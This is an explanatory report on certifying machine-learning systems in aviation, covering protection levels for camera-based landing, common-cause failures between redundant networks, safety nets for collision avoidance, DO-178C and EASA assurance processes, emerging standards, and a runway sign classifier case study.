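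Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how far such undetected faults could move the estimated position. The result, called a protection level, is a limit that the true error exceeds only with a chosen small probability. If the protection level is larger than the error allowed for the landing, the system signals that it is unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

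Calculating the protection level requires a list of possible faults, such as one bad corner, and the probability of each. Without that list the protection level would be infinite, because a fault that fits the geometry perfectly can move the estimate any distance. The list is easier to justify for satellites, because many of their faults occur independently. But all four runway corners come from one image and one network, so glare or a wrong runway can corrupt them all at once.

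Software can also compare each position estimate with the previous one and reject a change the aircraft could not have made, such as 50 metres sideways between two video frames. Like the floating limiter, this check misses errors that grow slowly. At 30 frames a second, an error that grows by 10 centimetres a frame reaches 50 metres in about 17 seconds.

Other instruments can catch errors that look consistent in the camera image. A heading from inertial sensors would reveal the ten-pixel shift, and satellite navigation would reveal the choice of a parallel runway. But when two sources disagree, a third is usually needed to tell which is wrong.

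Satellite navigation may also be unavailable when the camera is most needed. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) presents camera-based landing as a complement to existing aids because it doesn't depend on radio transmitters at the airport or directly on satellites, whose signals can be jammed or faked. If an aircraft is using the camera because satellite signals are jammed, it can't check the camera against them.

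Published landing systems combine these elements in different ways. Bougacha and colleagues describe one by Ferreira and others that tracks the runway and turns its apparent orientation into guidance commands for uncrewed aircraft. They note that most such systems use private data or a single simulator, which makes their results hard to compare. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* points out that geometric checks examine the predicted corners but not the features inside the network that produced them.

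### Common-cause failure

A second network can check the first, but its value depends on how often both fail together. Suppose that low sun on a wet runway occurs on one landing in 1,000, and that each of two camera networks fails on half of those landings and on one in 10,000 of the others. Each network then fails on about six landings in 10,000 overall.

The two networks fail together on a quarter of the landings with low sun and a wet runway, which is about once in 4,000 landings overall. That is 700 times as often as if their failures were independent, when they would fail together about once in 2.8 million landings, even though neither network influences the other. A third network of the same kind would improve the rate only to one in 8,000.

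If the second network is replaced with a sensor that sunlight does not affect and that fails on one landing in 10,000 in all conditions, it and the first network fail together about once in 17 million landings. Different architectures or training runs can make two networks less alike, but they cannot restore information that glare has removed from the image.

Exact copies of a system share even more faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy. Engineers defend against these faults by using different designs. Four channels running the same control laws, like those on the F-15, protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the laws. NASA could accept that limitation because it had verified the laws by conventional means.

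### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Where a complete reference table exists, engineers can correct a network's errors instead of monitoring it. A safety net consists of a network and a list of every input the network gets wrong, stored with the correct answers. The software first looks for the input in the list. If the input is there, the software returns the stored answer. Otherwise it runs the network.

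*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, applies this to simplified versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. The team trained networks on every point in the reference tables, compared their answers with the tables and stored all the errors. Memorising the data was the goal here, so the team did not need separate test data. The results were:

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
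|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the list | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors in the list | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the reference at every point by construction. A worse network makes the list longer but the answers no less correct. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the real system needs only one per second.

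The memory savings are less convincing. The team compares its totals with the at least 4,096 MiB needed for an ACAS X table, but the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. Storing only the correct instruction for each point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets use. The team estimates that a more compact list would reduce the vertical system's memory use to about 20 MiB.

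The guarantee covers only the points in the table. In flight, the software rounds the situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. An earlier version by Damour and others (2021) used solvers to compare the network with the table throughout small boxes of inputs and listed every box where the solvers could not prove agreement. This method covers the space between points, but the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and used only one value for the time to closest approach.

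A runway detector cannot have such a safety net, because it has no reference table. Engineers could store the images on which it failed in testing, but a camera would almost never record exactly the same pixels again. The method suits networks that compress a table, such as NASA's coefficient network.

### How much the backup has to do

Runtime assurance is arguably the most transferable idea from the early programmes. It does not depend on the number of inputs or weights, and engineers can replace the network without repeating a proof about its internals. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also aims to restrict when a learned controller may act in current systems, without having to verify the controller fully. Under the approach in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the network may still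 behave unexpectedly, but this should not affect safety.

The main objection to the method is that engineers must then prove that the monitor and the backup are reliable, instead of the network. Suppose a camera network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 10,000, and the limit for the whole system is one in a billion. The monitor can then miss at most one in 100,000 of these errors. To show this by testing, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 network errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. Collecting that many errors in normal service would take three billion landings, as many as testing the whole system directly.

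The method therefore saves work only if engineers can verify the monitor some other way. They could do this for the floating limiter, which is a few lines of conventional code with a clear specification, and largely for the lidar detector, whose guarantee comes from geometry. They cannot yet do it for a monitor that must recognise every misleading image.

A backup is also harder to find. NASA's F-15 was undamaged, so the conventional control laws could still fly it. On a damaged aircraft, the network would be most useful when those laws worked worst. A landing system has a simpler option, since the crew or autopilot can abandon the approach and climb away, provided the aircraft has enough height and speed, and enough fuel to try again or reach another airport. A driverless car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous.

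## Development processes and certification rules

A certification authority has to approve the network, the monitor and the backup before an airline can use them. Authorities judge software largely by how its developers built it, because testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required in aviation.

### How DO-178C builds confidence

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, sets objectives for each stage of software development and leaves the methods to the developers. For every objective that applies, the developers must show evidence that they met it. The number of objectives depends on the design assurance level, which follows from the worst effect a failure could have:

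| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

A software level describes how strict the development process was, not how often the software fails. Nobody measures whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Instead, the argument is that such a strict process leaves very few mistakes.

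The level also depends on the aircraft. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, a catastrophic failure requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many light aircraft.

Much of the confidence comes from traceability. Suppose a system must warn the crew before the aircraft crosses a holding line without permission. Engineers turn this into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They can then trace from requirements to find any that lack code or a test, and trace back from the code to find any that serves no requirement.

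### Where the trace breaks

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a trained network lacks these links between its requirements and its weights. A network may be required to recognise airport signs in fog, but no identifiable group of weights does this. Most weights affect the output for most images, and retraining with 100 additional foggy images changes nearly all the weights, including those that matter in sunshine.

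Under DO-178C, developers also report derived requirements, which are details they add during design that have no parent requirement. A programmer who decides to ignore signs less than ten pixels wide would write that rule down for safety engineers to review, but a network can learn the same rule from its training images without anyone noticing.

Engineers can instead link requirements to data by labeling each training image with the requirements it serves. They can then show, for example, that the training set includes images of fog, but they still have to test whether the network learned to read signs in fog.

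For level D, Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C without changing it. They treat training as part of system design and give the trained network to the software team as a detailed design, from which that team writes code. The network then replaces the low-level requirements, for which DO-178C sets no objectives at level D. The researchers concluded that conventional methods can meet every level D objective, provided the network does not learn in service. They rejected treating the weights as a configuration file, because engineers would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces.

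This is a sensible reading of the standard. It works because the standard requires less evidence when a failure would be minor, and it does not make the weights any easier to understand.

### What the early guides added

NASA's 2002 guide dealt with the same difficulty by extending an ordinary software process. Mackall and colleagues started from IEEE/EIA 12207, a general standard for the software life cycle, and added checks for neural networks at each stage:

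- The project team should include neural network experts as well as engineers who have tested safety-critical systems.
- Reviewers check the requirements for the learning algorithm, the network's layout, the training data and the rule for stopping training.
- During design, engineers train the network on increasingly complex data until it reaches the lowest error with the fewest weights. They then freeze the weights and test the network on other data.
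- Code reviews and tests cover the program that runs the network but not the training.
- Integration tests check that the network and the software around it exchange data in the right form.
- For validation, engineers use test facilities of low, medium and high fidelity, analyse the effects of failures and have pilots evaluate the aircraft. For a network that learns in flight, they also measure how long it takes to adapt.

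In 2007 Laura Pullum, Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah followed Taylor's earlier book with a full guide, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*, aligned with the IEEE standard for software verification and validation. The guide covered configuration control and iterative development, both of which have become more important with deep networks.

Configuration control means recording the exact version of everything that goes into a product, so that a team can rebuild it and explain any change. Conventional software mainly requires records of the source code and the tools that compile it, while a neural network also requires records of the training data, the architecture, and the training algorithm with its settings. If a retrained runway detector misses twice as many wet runways than before, engineers need these records to find out what changed. The NASA specification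 shows how easily such information is lost, since nobody recorded which subnetworks had narrower flight envelopes.

Network developers also work in cycles of training a network, finding its weak points and changing the data or the design. Conventional aviation projects move through fixed phases and produce approved documents at the end of each one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes this mismatch as a recurring problem for machine learning in aviation. Retraining takes a lot of work to verify because it can change any of the network's behaviour. Engineers can often use the trace to find which tests to repeat after a small change to ordinary code, but they must repeat every test after retraining because the trace can't narrow them down.

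### Obstacles for networks that learn in flight

DO-178B required software in service to behave as it did in testing, and Jacklin and colleagues report a general feeling that systems that learn during operation could not meet this condition. They cite Santhanam's reply that an adaptive program still gives the same results if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. This is correct, but a pilot may restart the controller in flight from a state that nobody tested.

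Jacklin and colleagues considered three other questions harder: whether learning converges on a good answer, does so within a few seconds, and stays stable. Convergence can fail even after learning has succeeded. Once the controller works well, its commands hardly change, so most of the variation in the sensor readings is noise, and the algorithm starts to learn from it. Engineers can switch learning off at that point or add small deliberate control movements, but both remedies are hard to verify analytically. The team also advised against using a learning system where a simpler one would do, such as a controller that selects stored settings based on speed and altitude.

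Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, hoped that process guides for learning systems would help shape DO-178C, then in development. The finished standard has supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, but none on learning systems.

In 2015 Siddhartha Bhattacharyya, Darren Cofer and others examined the problem again for NASA in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*. They found that adaptive control is most useful in situations that engineers did not foresee, which conflicts with aviation's need to specify behaviour in advance. No process can remove this conflict entirely.

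For now, the industry has excluded systems that learn in service. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a joint project by aircraft makers, suppliers, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would not include them.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's learning assurance applies to networks that engineers train beforehand. Aviation software projects traditionally follow a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA and Daedalean proposed a W, which adds a second V for the data and training:

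1. Engineers write requirements for the learned part of the system and define its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, check that it represents the domain and separate the training data from the test data.
3. They choose an architecture and a training method, then train the network.
4. They test the trained network for accuracy and for stability under small changes to its inputs.
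5. They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted network to see whether it kept the properties they had already verified.
7. They test it against the original requirements and check the data and training process again, independently.

Most of these steps have a counterpart in the early guides:

| Task | Early guides | EASA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
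| Set operating limits | Ranges for each physical input | Operational design domain | Inherited, but for images the limits describe the scene, not the input |
| Record the network design and training method | Required | Required | Inherited |
| Check the training data | No gaps between data points | Complete, representative and correctly labelled | Extended |
| Measure accuracy | Smallest, largest and average error on test data | Also a calculated limit on the error for new data | New statistical requirement |
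| Check small input changes | Sensitivity analysis | Stability and robustness throughout the domain | Same aim, mostly new methods |
| Check the installed version | Weights unchanged after loading | Behaviour preserved after conversion | Extended |
| Explain the network | Extracted rules | Explanations suited to users and authorities | Extended |
| Monitor it in service | Monitors for networks that learn in flight | Monitoring for falling performance and changing conditions | New purpose |
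| Show that learning in flight is stable | Stability proofs and adaptation times | Not needed for frozen weights | Dropped |

The early guides therefore already contained much of the structure used later. They were less helpful for showing that data represent an open-ended set of images, or for predicting errors on new images. EASA requires evidence on both points, but the requirement does not provide a method for producing it.

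In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a tool that uses AI may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. If engineers rely on unverified output for a safety-related task, they should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. This rule could matter for projects that label training images with another network, as the LARD 2.0 team did, because checking every label by hand would remove much of the benefit.

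### Rules and standards in late 2026

The W-shaped process is still guidance. The rules and the industry standard that would support it were unfinished in early December 2026.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been writing a machine learning standard with EUROCAE since 2019. The standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. The two organisations also published a comparison of existing standards with machine learning development, which SAE issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presented a draft of the new standard to an FAA meeting. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers, and all learning must take place before the system enters service. Developers cannot use it for anything above level C, or the equivalent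 levels for ground systems. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

The draft introduces a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat the constituent as a single unit for assurance, so they can apply the new standard only to it and use existing standards for the rest of the aircraft.

Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. At the August 2025 FAA meeting, the publication target was June 2026. EUROCAE later gave a target of the third quarter of 2026, and its working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is due in mid-2027.

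EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and consultation ran until March 2026. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers data-driven systems at EASA's AI Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. These levels describe the role of people and are separate from design assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

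The proposal does not allow learning in operation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems" and initially limiting how critical such systems may be. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. Its September 2026 account of its AI work lists only the first proposal.

In June 2026 EASA also released a third version of the concept paper that sets out its technical guidance, and took comments until 12 August. The new version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Engineers can train a network by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze its weights, so including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight.

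The FAA set out its general position in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps learning in service. It calls for gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses, and for industry standards where possible. It does not rule out learning in service, but treats it as a separate problem that would need assurance throughout a system's life. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* refers to initial FAA guidance alongside EASA's. The technical questions are still open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, finds "uncertainty around how to employ them and certify them confidently".

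### The runway sign classifier

An experimental system for reading airport signs shows how far developers can get with DO-178C alone. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, considered three versions with different design assurance levels:

- A pilot's aid that displays the signs would need level D, because the pilot still watches the surroundings.
- A safety monitor that warns the crew or brakes at a holding sign would need level C.
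- A system that lets the aircraft taxi by itself would need level A or B, depending on the aircraft.

The team built the first version with one network. To reach level C, they added a second network and a conventional monitor that compares the two. Under an established principle of aircraft design, engineers may develop each of two parts to a lower level than the whole system if the parts are independent and neither can cause the dangerous effect by failing alone. Each network therefore needed only level D.

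The team made the two networks as different as they could. One is a YOLOv2 detector, which finds signs in a single pass, built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector, which first proposes likely regions and then examines them. A different person built it in Python and trained it on images from X-Plane. The team kept the two datasets in separate version-controlled stores so that images could not leak between them. The design also required different electronic hardware, but the team did not test the networks on flight computers.

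The monitor forwards the first network's output only if both networks identify the same sign and their bounding boxes overlap by at least 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The team chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

That is a loose test of position. If one of two equal boxes moves sideways by half its width, the overlap is still 0.33 and the monitor accepts it. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlaps, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. The curve the team fitted implies about 0.15.

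The team then went through 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D:

| Treatment | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Reviews of the written requirements; tests of the network in place of a design review |
| Met for the network model only | 4 | Tests that would normally use the compiled program |
| Justified by the two-network design | 5 | Trace from requirements to weights; structural coverage |

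Familiar methods therefore met more than half of these objectives, though some of the methods needed adapting. For example, the team treated the training images as requirements and tagged each with its airport, weather, time of day and camera position. Software then produced a table showing which images served which requirement.

The table shows gaps in the data. It lists 552 images, but the weather tags add up to only 480, so 72 images appear to have no weather tag. There are also 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 possible combinations of airport, weather, time, distance, height and sideways position, and 552 images can cover at most 43% of them.

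The approach is weakest on the five objectives in the last row. One of them, the analysis of how software components exchange data and control each other, does not really belong there, because the team noted that conventional methods could meet it. For the other four, the two-network design substitutes for the missing evidence. If one network has learned something unintended, the other will probably disagree, and the monitor will block the output.

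This reasoning holds only for faults that the networks do not share. Both datasets come from simulators and cover the same three US airports and the same listed conditions. If both networks miss a faded holding sign, their outputs match and the monitor has nothing to block. This is the most dangerous failure for a system that should warn the crew or brake at such signs. The team measured how closely the boxes overlapped but did not report how often both networks failed on the same image, which is the most important figure for the independence argument.

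Dmitriev and colleagues also compared their objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance. They found no EASA counterpart for structural coverage or for the trace from requirements to weights, so the guidance does not restore these parts of DO-178C. They also found no counterpart for checking that test procedures are correct, which they thought might be a gap.

### People who worked on both generations

Several people who worked on the early programmes also contributed to this work. Johann Schumann contributed to NASA's 2002 guide and helped develop the Confidence Tool before he worked on the sign classifier. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who developed the grid method for fuel gauges, took part in the 2020 AVSI project and is now secretary of the EUROCAE group writing ED-324. Darren Cofer worked on the 2015 NASA study and later presented the EASA and Collins project on formal methods.

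This continuity helps explain why the new documents resemble the old guides and why their authors are so cautious about learning in flight, but it is not evidence that the older methods work on images.

### What authorities have approved

There appears to be no public record of a civil aviation authority approving a deep perception network for a safety-critical function on a passenger aircraft by early December 2026. In September, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as something the industry was exploring. As evidence for level C, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites research studies such as the sign classifier, not products in service. NASA's networks flew on a research aircraft, which did not need civil certification.

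An authority can approve a system before the standards are finished by agreeing special conditions with the individual applicant. The analysis by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel also suggests that a level D system could qualify under the existing rules. When ARP6983 appears, its first issue will go no higher than level C. That might be enough for a camera-based landing system on a light aircraft, but one whose failure could destroy an airliner would need level A.
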